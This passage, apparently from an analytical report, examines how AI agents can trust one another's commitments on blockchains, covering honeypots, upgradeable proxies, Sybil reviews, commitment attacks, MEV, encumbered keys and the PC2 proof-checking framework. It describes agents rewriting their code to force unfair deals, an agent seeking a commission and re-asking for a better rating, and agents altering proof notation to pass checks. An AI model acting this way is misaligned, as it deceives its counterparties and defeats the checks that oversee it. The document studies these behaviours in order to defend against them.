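Other honeypots rely on quirks of the compiler, which translates source code into executable code, or on details that the website Etherscan leaves out when it displays a contract. According to *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019), honeypot creators often publish their source code so that victims notice the supposed mistake.

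Torres and colleagues built a tool that works through the paths a program can take when it runs. It flagged 690 of about 2 million contracts, many of them copies of one another. The team found source code for 323 distinct programs and confirmed that 282 were honeypots, which had taken about $90,000 from 240 victims. Most victims were trying to exploit someone else's error, but the team notes that a honeypot disguised as a lottery could also catch an honest player.

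Victims could have looked at the contract's past transactions and at other people's comments. 71% of the successful honeypots caught only one victim, which suggests that later visitors did look. Of the 20 successful honeypots with comments on Etherscan, 16 succeeded before the first comment appeared. Running a detection tool would be safer still for Alder, but a clean result isn't a guarantee. The machine-learning method in *A Data Science Approach* found honeypots that the earlier tool had missed.

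#### Code that changes after inspection

Nobody can edit a contract on Ethereum once it is published, but developers need to correct mistakes, so they often divide a contract into two parts. A *proxy* keeps the address and the money, and passes each request to a second contract that contains the rules. If the proxy is upgradeable, an administrator can replace the second contract without changing the address.

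*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts published by September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies and that 32.2% of those were upgradeable, or about one in 22 of all contracts. The example code for ERC-8183 is also upgradeable, so its administrator could replace the rules while the contract holds Alder's 100 tokens.

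*Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) warns that auditing these contracts before publication isn't enough. Before paying, Alder should find out who, if anyone, can change the rules. *UPC Sentinel* (2025) detects upgradeable proxies from the code on the blockchain, without needing the source code. *Specification is Law* (2022) proposes proxies that accept changes only from a trusted deployer, so Alder would have to trust that deployer instead of Birch.

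A rarer method was to replace the code at the address itself. An attacker used it in 2023 against Tornado Cash, a payment-hiding service whose TORN token holders vote on upgrades. On May 20 the holders approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as an earlier one, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker had won the voters' trust with one program and then put another at the same address.

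The new program gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the system. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker stole 483,000 TORN and swapped most of them for about $890,000. Six days after the takeover, a vote approved the attacker's proposal to return control.

The voters had assumed that the code at an address can't change. The attacker had to delete the proposed program before putting a new one in its place, so the voters could have checked whether the program was able to delete itself. The co-founder of the auditing company CertiK told Fortune (2023) that outside auditors should review every proposal, but that this is slow and expensive and the industry doesn't do it.

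Ethereum has since closed this route. *EIP-6780 restricts SELFDESTRUCT to same-transaction contracts* explains that a contract can now delete its code only within the transaction that created it. Dedaub (2023) had found just 735 cases of long-lived contracts changing their code this way, so the change disrupted little. The rule doesn't affect upgradeable proxies, which are far more common.

#### Source code that belongs to another program

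Ethereum stores only compiled code, which is very hard for people to read. Verification services therefore compile the source code submitted for a contract, compare the result with the code on the blockchain, and publish the source if the two match. Ma and colleagues examined three leading services, including Etherscan, and found 19 exploitable flaws. Some would have let a developer hide a backdoor behind harmless source code, and others would have let a competitor attach false source code to somebody else's contract. By the time the study appeared, the services had confirmed 15 of the flaws and fixed eight, mostly by removing automatic steps that made verification more convenient.

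One remaining flaw was that the services checked a contract but not its libraries, the separate programs it calls. Saddle Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had published the corrected source of a library, but its contract was still calling an old version that miscalculated prices, which led to a loss of $7.2 million. The services thought that users should watch for such mismatches themselves and were considering adding warnings. Alder can compile the source of the contract and all its libraries on its own machine, as it would before checking an attestation report.

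### Who is behind an address

Even if a contract's code works as described and can't be changed, an evaluator decides whether it pays out, and that evaluator may belong to Birch. Crapis and colleagues refer users to another standard for this problem, ERC-8004, which has been running on Ethereum since January 2026. It provides separate registries for agents' identities, reviews of agents and independent checks of their work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that ERC-8183 directly links an agent's ability to attract jobs to how much money others entrust to it. This creates an incentive to fake a good record in the ERC-8004 registries.

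For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and review record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, along with the files linked to those records, the transaction fees, and payments to agents. The data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews. The registry for independent checks was not yet in operation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
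|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row is the study's estimate of how many agents are live. It may be too high, because a file can declare a service that doesn't work. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and 1% of the accounts owned 58.5% of the agents. This can happen without fraud, since platforms register agents for their customers and an owner may reserve an identity before using it. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

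#### The price of a reputation

The registry bars an agent's owner or operator from reviewing the agent, but the owner can open a new account and post a review with it. Reviewers don't need to have hired the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews came without evidence of a payment or a task. An owner can also transfer an identity to somebody else, so the agent now using it may not be the one that earned its reviews.

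The registry's own summary of an agent's reviews is a plain average. If n reviews average m on a scale that ends at 100, the number of perfect scores needed to raise the average to a target τ is

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, for less than six cents on any of the three blockchains. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of that review.

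Reviewers can enter almost any number as a score, including numbers above 100, and they use the same field for ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

#### Finding the Sybil identities

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers who shared a source. A shared source doesn't prove common control, because a platform might fund accounts for many separate customers. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates. But the largest groups also reviewed many agents one after another, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

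On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged 59.2% of reviewers were only 45 accounts, but they wrote 96.3% of the scored reviews. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't establish whether anybody lost money by relying on the scores.

ERC-8004's designers never presented the raw average as trustworthy. They warn that it is open to Sybil attacks and expect users to choose which reviewers to count, with the help of services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those services don't exist yet, and propose changing the standard itself:

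- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
- Fix a unit and a range for each kind of score, and never average different kinds together.
- Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
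- Make influence cost more when more money depends on the score, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
- Limit the influence of each funding source and not just of each account.

The team has not built or tested these changes. The last one would also catch fewer Sybil identities once their owners expected it and paid for each account separately.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits what Sybil identities can take instead of trying to identify them. It records how much each agent will risk on each other agent it trusts. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough remaining capacity connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose only two honest agents trust Birch, each with 10 tokens, and no honest agent trusts any of Birch's other identities. Birch can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit, but honest agents will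 never have more than 20 tokens at risk with the whole group. Each payment ties up capacity until the buyer reports on the work. A good report frees that capacity, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. Trust in the network starts with a set of agents that the design assumes are honest, so someone still has to choose them well. A new provider has to pay one of these agents a fee to get started.

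## Commitments overridden by earlier or hidden ones

Suppose Birch pays 50 tokens into a contract with Alder and will lose them unless it sends Alder its complete results by noon. Alder has compiled the code itself, nobody can change the contract, and an honest laboratory will judge the results. But a week earlier Birch paid 200 tokens into a contract with a third firm, Cedar, and it will lose those if it sends Alder anything useful. Birch would rather lose 50 tokens than 200, so it breaks its promise to Alder. Alder's checks were correct, but they covered only one of Birch's commitments.

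In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) define a *side contract* as a contract that a player sets up to act for it in another game. Developers usually show that a smart contract is safe by analysing only the moves the contract itself offers. Landis and Schwartzbach object that players can deploy their own contracts, which may commit them to moves that would otherwise make no sense. Alder can't rule this out by searching one blockchain, because the side contract may be on another.

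### Contracts that remove options

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player, who chooses a branch, and each end point gives the payoffs. A contract matters to the other players only because of the moves it rules out, so setting one up is itself a move, in which a player cuts off some of its own branches. The player must leave itself at least one branch at every point and make the same cut at any points it won't be able to tell apart when it moves.

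An example adapted from Landis and Schwartzbach shows why the order of these moves matters. Birch has a coin and can keep it or give it to Alder. Alder can then destroy a machine that the firms own together, which costs each firm the equivalent of 10 coins.

| Birch | Alder | Alder's payoff | Birch's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the coin | Leaves the machine alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the coin | Leaves the machine alone | 1 | 0 |
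| Keeps the coin | Destroys the machine | −10 | −9 |
| Gives the coin | Destroys the machine | −9 | −10 |

Without contracts, Birch keeps the coin. Alder can threaten to destroy the machine, but Birch ignores the threat because carrying it out would only hurt Alder.

Now suppose both firms can deploy contracts and Alder goes first. Alder cuts off the branch in which Birch keeps the coin and the machine survives. Birch now gets −9 for keeping the coin and 0 for giving it away, so it gives Alder the coin. If Birch goes first, it cuts off the branch in which it gives the coin away. Alder would then get −10 by committing to destroy the machine and 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing and Birch keeps the coin. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy a contract that cuts off nothing.

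Economists call the player who commits first the leader, a term that goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a market with one dominant firm. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to the strategy s that maximises

u_L(s, f(s)),

where u_L is the leader's payoff and f(s) is the follower's best reply to s. In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule r that sets its strategy according to what the follower does. The follower then chooses the strategy t that maximises its own payoff, u_F(r(t), t). Birch's original promise to cooperate only if Alder did was a friendly rule of this kind, but a leader can also use one to punish any reply it dislikes. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract is equivalent to the Stackelberg case. Giving both players in a two-player game a contract is equivalent to the reverse case.

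### Games that commitments don't change

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on other players' commitments. A game is *Stackelberg resilient* if giving every player such a commitment, in any order, does not change the equilibrium payoffs. The coin game is not resilient. A game is trivially resilient if all the players prefer the same outcome and would reach it without commitments.

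#### Two escrow designs

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow is not resilient. In the earlier example, Alder buys a file worth 130 for 100 tokens, and each firm deposits 50. Suppose both have paid in, and Birch commits first to sending unreadable data unless Alder commits to complaining when it receives the *right* file. If Alder obeys, it gets the file but loses its deposit, for a payoff of −20. If it refuses, it loses at least 100, so it obeys.

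Birch gains nothing from this, because it gets 100 in an honest sale too. The theorem assumes that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes picks the one that is worse for the other side. The formal proof also doesn't cover unreadable data, so the seller has to threaten to send a wrong file instead. That works only if the deposit is smaller than the buyer's gain from the trade, here 30. Landis and Schwartzbach say that threatening to send unreadable data works however large the deposit is.

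The threat also depends on Alder being able to commit. Alder complains only after Birch has sent the file, so Birch can base its rule only on a binding promise from Alder. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the design is safe when only one side can commit, so Alder would be safer here if it could not bind itself.

The other design, by Schwartzbach alone, is resilient. Only the buyer pays in at first, and the firms add deposits only if there is a dispute, which an evaluator then decides. If x is the price and γ is the probability that the evaluator gets it wrong, the proof requires γ to be below one half and the deposit λ to satisfy

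xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

For a price of 100 and an error rate of 10%, the deposit must be between about 11 and 900 tokens. Forcing a false dispute now hurts Birch, because the evaluator will sometimes wrongly side with Alder. With deposits of 100, Birch would average 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 tokens from such a dispute, less than the 100 it would get from an honest sale.

#### A threat against a threat

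A third party can sometimes protect the victim of a threat, but only if it commits early enough. In a game from the same paper, Alder chooses left or right. If it goes left, Cedar picks the outcome, and if it goes right, Birch does. The table ranks the outcomes for each firm, with 4 the best:

| Outcome | Who picks it | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Cedar, after Alder goes left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
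| X | Cedar, after Alder goes left | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | Birch, after Alder goes right | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | Birch, after Alder goes right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, Alder goes right and Birch picks Y. But suppose Alder can commit first and Birch second. Alder commits to going left unless Birch commits to Z. If Alder went left, Cedar would pick X, which is Birch's worst outcome, so Birch commits to Z.

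If Cedar commits before Alder and Birch, it can promise to pick W if Alder makes this threat. Birch would then defy Alder, because it prefers W to Z, and Alder would do worse than under Y. Alder therefore never makes the threat. If Cedar commits last, the threat works again, because by then Cedar would be choosing between W and X, and everyone knows it prefers X.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when k players can commit is also resilient when fewer can, so it is enough to test the game with every player able to commit. An efficient algorithm can do this for two players who see each other's moves. With three players and some hidden moves, the problem is NP-hard even if only one player can commit, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient general method.

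### Bidders who stop competing

In an auction, one bidder's commitment can make the others stop bidding against each other. Each new block on a blockchain has limited space, so users bid to get their transactions in by offering tips to the block's producer. Suppose three users compete for two places, and a place is worth 6 to the first, 8 to the second and 10 to the third. Ordinarily the second and third users each bid just over 6 to beat the first.

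Now suppose the user with the highest valuation commits first. It will bid almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and just over 6 if they don't. If they agree, it takes one place and they enter a lottery for the other. Ignoring the tiny bids, the average gains are:

| | Ordinary auction | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| User who values a place at 6 | 0 | 3 |
| User who values a place at 8 | 2 | 4 |
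| User who values a place at 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Block producer | 12 | 0 |

Everyone but the producer prefers the lottery. If the lowest valuation were 3 instead of 6, the middle user would refuse the lottery because it could win a place for 3 and gain 5.

The user with the lowest valuation can also lead, by threatening to bid more than a place is worth to it. This can hurt the user with the highest valuation, although Landis and Schwartzbach describe the attack as good for all the users. In one of their examples, with valuations in the proportions 2, 4 and 6, the threat leaves that user with 3 on average instead of 4.

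For n users with valuations v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ and m places, they prove that the attack works if, for some k below m,

(vₙ₋ₖ₊₁ − B)/vₙ₋ₘ < (n − k)/(n − m).

Here k is the number of users who get a guaranteed place, including the leader, and B is a base fee that everyone pays. The condition requires that the kth-highest valuation not be too far above the highest valuation among users who would ordinarily miss out. The result covers ordinary first-price auctions and EIP-1559, the fee rule that Ethereum adopted in 2021. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) extend it to second-price auctions, in which winners pay the highest losing bid. They also show that the condition almost certainly holds for uniformly distributed valuations if users outnumber places by less than 53%. For Pareto distributions, which can include a few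 very high valuations, the limit depends on the distribution's shape and approaches about 69%.

These theorems assume that the users know each other's valuations, care only about their average gain and can deploy contracts at negligible cost. The last assumption is hard to meet in practice, because a contract also needs a place in a block. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest reusing one contract for many blocks or putting it on a cheaper blockchain.

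Landis and Schwartzbach also consider two defences, but haven't shown that either would work in practice. Users could commit to refusing, but this helps only if enough of them do so before the attacker commits. The fee rule could instead include a lottery from the start, but it would have to take users' valuations into account, and Landis and Schwartzbach don't know how to get users to report them truthfully.

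### Racing to commit first

An AI agent that can prove what its code is may have a similar reason to hurry. Suppose Birch's agent can prove its code to Alder's agent whether or not Alder's agent wants to see the proof. Birch's agent could rewrite itself so that it can accept only a deal that favours Birch, then prove the change to Alder's agent. If Alder's agent simply picks its best remaining option, it takes the deal.

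Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalises this to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents threaten others when they expect it to work, and give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. An agent counts as first if it fixes its commitment before it learns about the other's, even if it does so later in time, because the other's commitment then can't influence its choice.

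Kokotajlo worries that this pressure would make AI systems commit before they have thought enough. In one of his examples, two AGIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but thinks AI systems may be more exposed to it than people because they can make drastic commitments by changing their code.

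#### Refusing to give in

One reply is that racing to commit first helps only against agents who give in. Suppose Alder and Birch are dividing $10 and Alder considers $5 each fair. If Birch demands $6, Alder can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. Birch then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better asking for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help Birch, because Alder's answer depends only on the size of the demand.

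The reply also limits what the contract theorems show. They use subgame perfect equilibria, so they assume that a threatened player gives in whenever that is its best remaining option. Alder would be unwise to make the threat in the coin game against a player known to refuse unfair demands.

But Alder loses money by sometimes refusing. Against a Birch that demands $6 regardless, it averages about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by always agreeing. Birch might also have committed early because it expected most agents to give in. The two can also disagree about what is fair. If each believes it deserves $6, Alder accepts Birch's demand with a probability just below 4/6, so about a third of their deals fail. That is far less damaging than a war, and the damage grows gradually with the disagreement. Supporters of the reply have conceded that they can't derive it from first principles, so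 it remains a rule for particular games.

#### Slowing the race down

Another suggestion is to verify code only when both parties consent. A trusted device could confirm Birch's code only if both firms submitted the same text, so that Birch couldn't force an unfair commitment on Alder. Joint construction also requires both firms' consent, because neither can build the new agent alone. A public blockchain lacks this protection because anyone can read its contracts, so Alder can't credibly claim not to have seen Birch's.

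Another proposal is to require a delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment depending on what the others have decided, though this could start new races over the final decisions.

None of these proposals has a general proof. In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving the narrower claim that the method could keep the conflict from escalating into disaster if the two sides' demands overlap slightly.

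### The operator who sees everything first

In any game that isn't resilient, whoever decides the order of commitments can sell a favorable place in it. Landis and Schwartzbach assume a random order in their analysis of side contracts. On a blockchain, however, the producer of the next block chooses which pending transactions to include and in what order. It can read them before they take effect, simulate the results and insert its own. The blockchain industry calls the profit from this power *maximal extractable value*. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that the operators of commitment mechanisms for AI agents would have similar power.

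Suppose Alder's agent commits to buying a token for up to $105 when the price is $100. Someone who sees the order before it executes can buy first, push the price up to nearly $105, let Alder buy, and then sell. The mechanism carries out Alder's commitment exactly, but Alder pays almost $5 too much.

Block producers that could make commitments of their own might take even more. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models a buyer who values an immediate trade at 1 and loses a fraction of that value by waiting for the next block. If the buyer loses 10% by waiting, competition from later producers limits the next producer's charge to 0.1. But the next producer can commit to charging nothing if any later producer charges less than the full value. Later producers then can't win the buyer by undercutting, so the next producer can charge the full value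 of 1. Landis and Schwartzbach don't think the attack is feasible today, partly because most blockchains support too limited a set of instructions.

An auctioneer can also exploit seeing commitments early. If the bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. An auctioneer who sees both can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* points to auction designs that use signatures and commitment schemes to deal with a self-interested auctioneer. If bids stay sealed until bidding closes, the auctioneer doesn't learn the highest bid in time to place a fake one just below it.

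Sealing doesn't help if the operator supplies the information. The same paper gives the example of two drivers at a junction who follow random signals from a mediator. With honest signals, a driver's average payoff is about 4.3. A driver who bribes the mediator to always let it go fast while the other stops gets 7 before the bribe, so it could pay up to about 2.7 each time without losing out. An honest mediator would sometimes send the same signal, so no single signal proves bribery. A mediator that reports other agents' training or parameters could take bribes in the same way. Agents might also flood the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

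Cryptographic proofs can prevent a dishonest operator from falsely reporting a computation, under the proofs' stated assumptions, but they don't stop the operator from choosing a profitable order. Most systems in use in 2023 relied instead on watching operators and penalising those who cheated. This fails when a single act of cheating can bring in more than the penalty. The paper cites an incident from April 2023 that caused a loss of $20 million.

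### Keys with hidden restrictions

Alder has so far assumed that whoever signs as Birch is free to use Birch's key. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) explains why this may be false. Birch could keep its key inside a TEE that signs only what a certain program allows, or divide the key among several parties who can sign only together. Cryptographers call such a key *encumbered*, and its signatures look the same as those from any other key.

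Birch could use an encumbered key to rent out its identity by letting Cedar sign certain messages as Birch without learning the key. Birch could also promise to pay Alder after giving up the ability to sign that payment, in which case the promise would be genuine but Birch could no longer keep it.

In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform to show how fragile the assumption of a single owner is. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) examines the danger to organisations whose token holders vote on decisions, since an encumbered key lets a holder sell votes in secret. The paper was accompanied by working code for an encumbered wallet. It describes the short-term threat as limited because a few large holders still dominated most such organisations, so secret vote-buying could achieve little.

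The proposed remedy is a *proof of complete knowledge*. An ordinary proof that Birch can use a key doesn't show that Birch has the key itself, because a TEE or a group of parties could produce the same proof. A proof of complete knowledge shows that someone has seen the whole key, or could have. A correctly built encumbered wallet can't give such a proof, because once the key has leaked, the restrictions no longer limit what its owner can sign.

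Kelkar and colleagues proved their schemes secure and built a complete prototype, but wide use is still only a proposal. *DAO Decentralization* suggested that the TEEs in mobile phones could soon make the proofs practical if blockchains could check the necessary signatures more cheaply. Alder would then be relying on secure hardware again, in a phone that may belong to Birch.

Even a valid proof wouldn't reveal Birch's 200-token deposit with Cedar, because that contract changes what Birch wants to do without limiting what its key can sign. The proof also wouldn't show that only Birch has the key. And it conflicts with a useful kind of commitment, in which Birch locks its key in a TEE that will sign only the payment agreed with Alder. Birch could then no longer prove that the key is unrestricted, so Alder would have to check the program that controls the key instead.

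## Checking each action instead of the agent

Birch broke its promise to Alder because a hidden deal with Cedar had changed Birch's goals, and Alder's checks couldn't detect the change. Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2), a framework that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, checks an agent's actions instead of its goals. The agent works inside a closed system that controls the money and documents at stake, and each of its actions goes ahead only with a proof that the action respects the agreement. This proof concerns only the next action, whereas FairBot needed a proof about the other program, and such a proof may be impossible to find when that program is a neural network.

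### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from research on operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full access to the machine, so running a stranger's program inside it is fast but dangerous. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the kernel publish a safety policy and accept programs that came with a formal proof of obeying it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), set out the method in three stages:

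1. The program's author compiles it and proves that it obeys the policy.
2. The recipient works out from the program and the policy what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof with a short, simple program.
3. The recipient runs the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

The author has to find the proof, which usually takes far more work than checking it. The recipient doesn't need to trust the author or ask for a signature. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. Necula tested the method on packet filters, which pick out the network traffic an application needs. Filters hand-written in assembly language, with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than equivalents in a standard filter language, which checked each memory access as the filter ran.

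The recipient still has to trust the proof checker and the policy. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) reviews attacks on the policy, the logic, and the simplified models of the machine and its memory. These attacks can let a program carry out computations that its proof didn't rule out. Appel and Felten (2001) extended proof-carrying code to many more kinds of policy and considered how to show that the recipient's system meets its own obligations.

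### From signing to payment

PC2 applies this division of work to an agent's tool calls, the requests through which it acts on the world. In the main example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa:

1. Before signing anything, both sides use remote attestation to check which software the *Airlock* is running. The Airlock is the closed system, and its software is open for anyone to read.
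2. The two sides sign a formal contract. Its clauses must hold at every moment: the trip may commit at most €2,000 including fees, the passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every hotel booked must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The goal is a confirmed room for each night and a granted visa. Before work starts, the Airlock takes custody of the passport and a €300 escrow, which is separate from the travel budget.
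3. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and can act only through the contract's tools, which rate hotels, book rooms, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. It attaches a proof to each call.
4. The Airlock works out what the proof has to establish, checks it, and makes the call only if the proof is valid. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try again.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the €300 to the agency. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

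The family can't withhold payment for finished work, unlike a client who acts as its own evaluator under ERC-8183. But the agency earns nothing if the consulate refuses the visa, even if its agent did everything right.

#### What each proof has to show

Let a state s record everything the contract mentions, such as the money committed, the hotels' ratings and who has received the passport. Write C(s) if the clauses hold in s. Each tool comes with a model of its effects: D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting from s, could produce the state s′ at some moment while it runs. The agent sees only part of the state, called its view. It must prove that, for every state s that fits its view and satisfies C,

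D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

The proof therefore has to cover every fact hidden from the agent and every reply a service might give. Requiring at least one s′ excludes calls the model doesn't cover. Without this requirement, such a call would pass automatically, because "every possible outcome is acceptable" is true when the model lists no outcomes.

The situation can change while the agent is writing its proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that checks the deadline and ends the contract if necessary. The agent's proof has to allow for up to n runs of this routine, and the proof expires if there are more than n runs before the call.

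#### One call accepted, one rejected

Suppose the agent has committed no money yet and asks to book Hotel Aurora for the first night at €900. The contract's appointed expert, a particular model with a fixed prompt, has rated the hotel 8. The booking would keep the total below €2,000, the rating is above 7, and the passport stays where it is. The agent can prove all this with Lean's automatic tools, so the Airlock makes the booking.

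Before that, the agent had tried to book Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price was low enough, but the hotel had no recorded rating, so the statement to prove was false and no valid proof existed. The agent then asked the expert for a rating and got a 5. It asked again, hoping for a better one, and got the same 5 from the record.

The same check stops the agent when an email tells it to send the passport to an address that isn't the consulate's. The Airlock hasn't detected the commission or the fraudulent email, so an honest agent making the same requests by mistake would get the same answers.

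Motives still matter for choices the contract leaves open. If Belvedere had a rating of 7, the agency could book it for the commission even if a better hotel cost the same.

Many existing safeguards use fixed rules about which calls an agent may make. A limit of €600 a night would also keep three nights within €2,000, but it would block one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same models and information, no safe rule can allow a call that PC2 would have to reject. PC2 has this advantage only if the agent finds the proof for its call.

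### What the guarantee covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove four things about any agent, including one designed to cheat, and any sequence of requests:

- The clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even halfway through a call.
- If the contract pays out, the agent had reached the goal when payment began.
- If the contract ends early, one of the agreed reasons for ending it had arisen.
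- If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

Checking each action doesn't make the agent do the work. If the travel agency had a secret deal like Birch's with Cedar, its agent could stay idle until the deadline. The family would get its €300 back but have no trip, and it might still owe money for rooms already booked. The theorem also doesn't ensure that a bank completes a transfer the Airlock has ordered.

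### What everyone has to trust

None of the assumptions concerns the agent, so one review of the system can serve for every agent that uses it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties record who answers for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. The last column shows one plausible division:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Who answers for it |
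|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a "proof" of a false statement | The checker's developers |
| The Airlock checks the right statement for the right call | The agent changes the statement's meaning, or the call changes after the check | The Airlock's developers |
| The Airlock is running the software that the parties reviewed | The host forges the attestation report | The host and the chip's maker |
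| The control routine starts, maintains and ends the contract properly | The contract starts without the escrow, or closes too late | The routine's developers |
| The agent has no other way to act | It sends a payment or document by another route | The Airlock's provider |
| The models and records match what the tools and services do | A payment company charges more than its limit | The service and the tool's developers |
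| The expert's verdicts are sound | A hotel tailors its description to get a high rating | The parties who chose the expert |
| The contract says what the parties mean | A useless trip satisfies every clause | The parties |

A promise to pay for a failure doesn't make the failure less likely, so the parties need evidence for each assumption as well as someone who is liable.

#### The checker and the statement it checks

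In PC2's implementation, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof. Lean's developers (2026) list several independently written kernels and point out that when two disagree, the disagreement exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If the Airlock requires every kernel to accept a proof, one sound kernel is enough to block a false proof.

Adding more kernels doesn't help if they all check the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents submitting Lean proofs changed the notation, so that a valid proof no longer established what it was supposed to. To prevent this, PC2 has the Airlock write the statement directly in the kernel's language, where the agent's notation can't affect its meaning.

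#### The host and the agent's other routes

Because of the attacks on secure hardware, the parties would be safer with a neutral host for the Airlock. If the travel agency owned the machine and could forge its attestation report, it could run an altered Airlock that accepted any proof. Ciliberto and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that anyone may host an Airlock, on the grounds that the parties check what is running rather than who runs it. Elsewhere, they do describe an operator whom both sides trust.

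The host can isolate the agent by running it in a container or virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files or passwords. The agent may need only one network connection, to the company that runs its language model. That company sees everything the agent sends it, even if every tool call comes with a valid proof. In the travel contract, the agent never sees the passport's contents, so it can't leak them this way.

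Modelling everything an unconfined agent might do wouldn't be a practical alternative. If the agent could break a clause at any moment by some other route, no call would be provably safe, and the Airlock would reject every call.

#### Payments and confirmations

Ciliberto and colleagues show how an Airlock can keep actual spending within the budget. It records each payment in a ledger before sending the instruction to the payment company. For payment j, let r be the amount in the ledger, u the spending limit on the instruction and a the amount actually charged. The Airlock's records describe the real account correctly if

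aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j.

Added together, the charges can't exceed the total in the ledger, which the clause keeps at or below €2,000. The Airlock has to record the amount first because the company may charge the account before any receipt arrives. The argument also requires that only the Airlock can issue instructions and that the company respects their limits. If the company allows charges up to 5% over the limit, the Airlock has to record €945 for a €900 booking.

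A hotel booking involves a similar assumption. The Airlock can verify that a message came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the room to somebody else, so the goal protects the family only if the hotel honours its confirmations.

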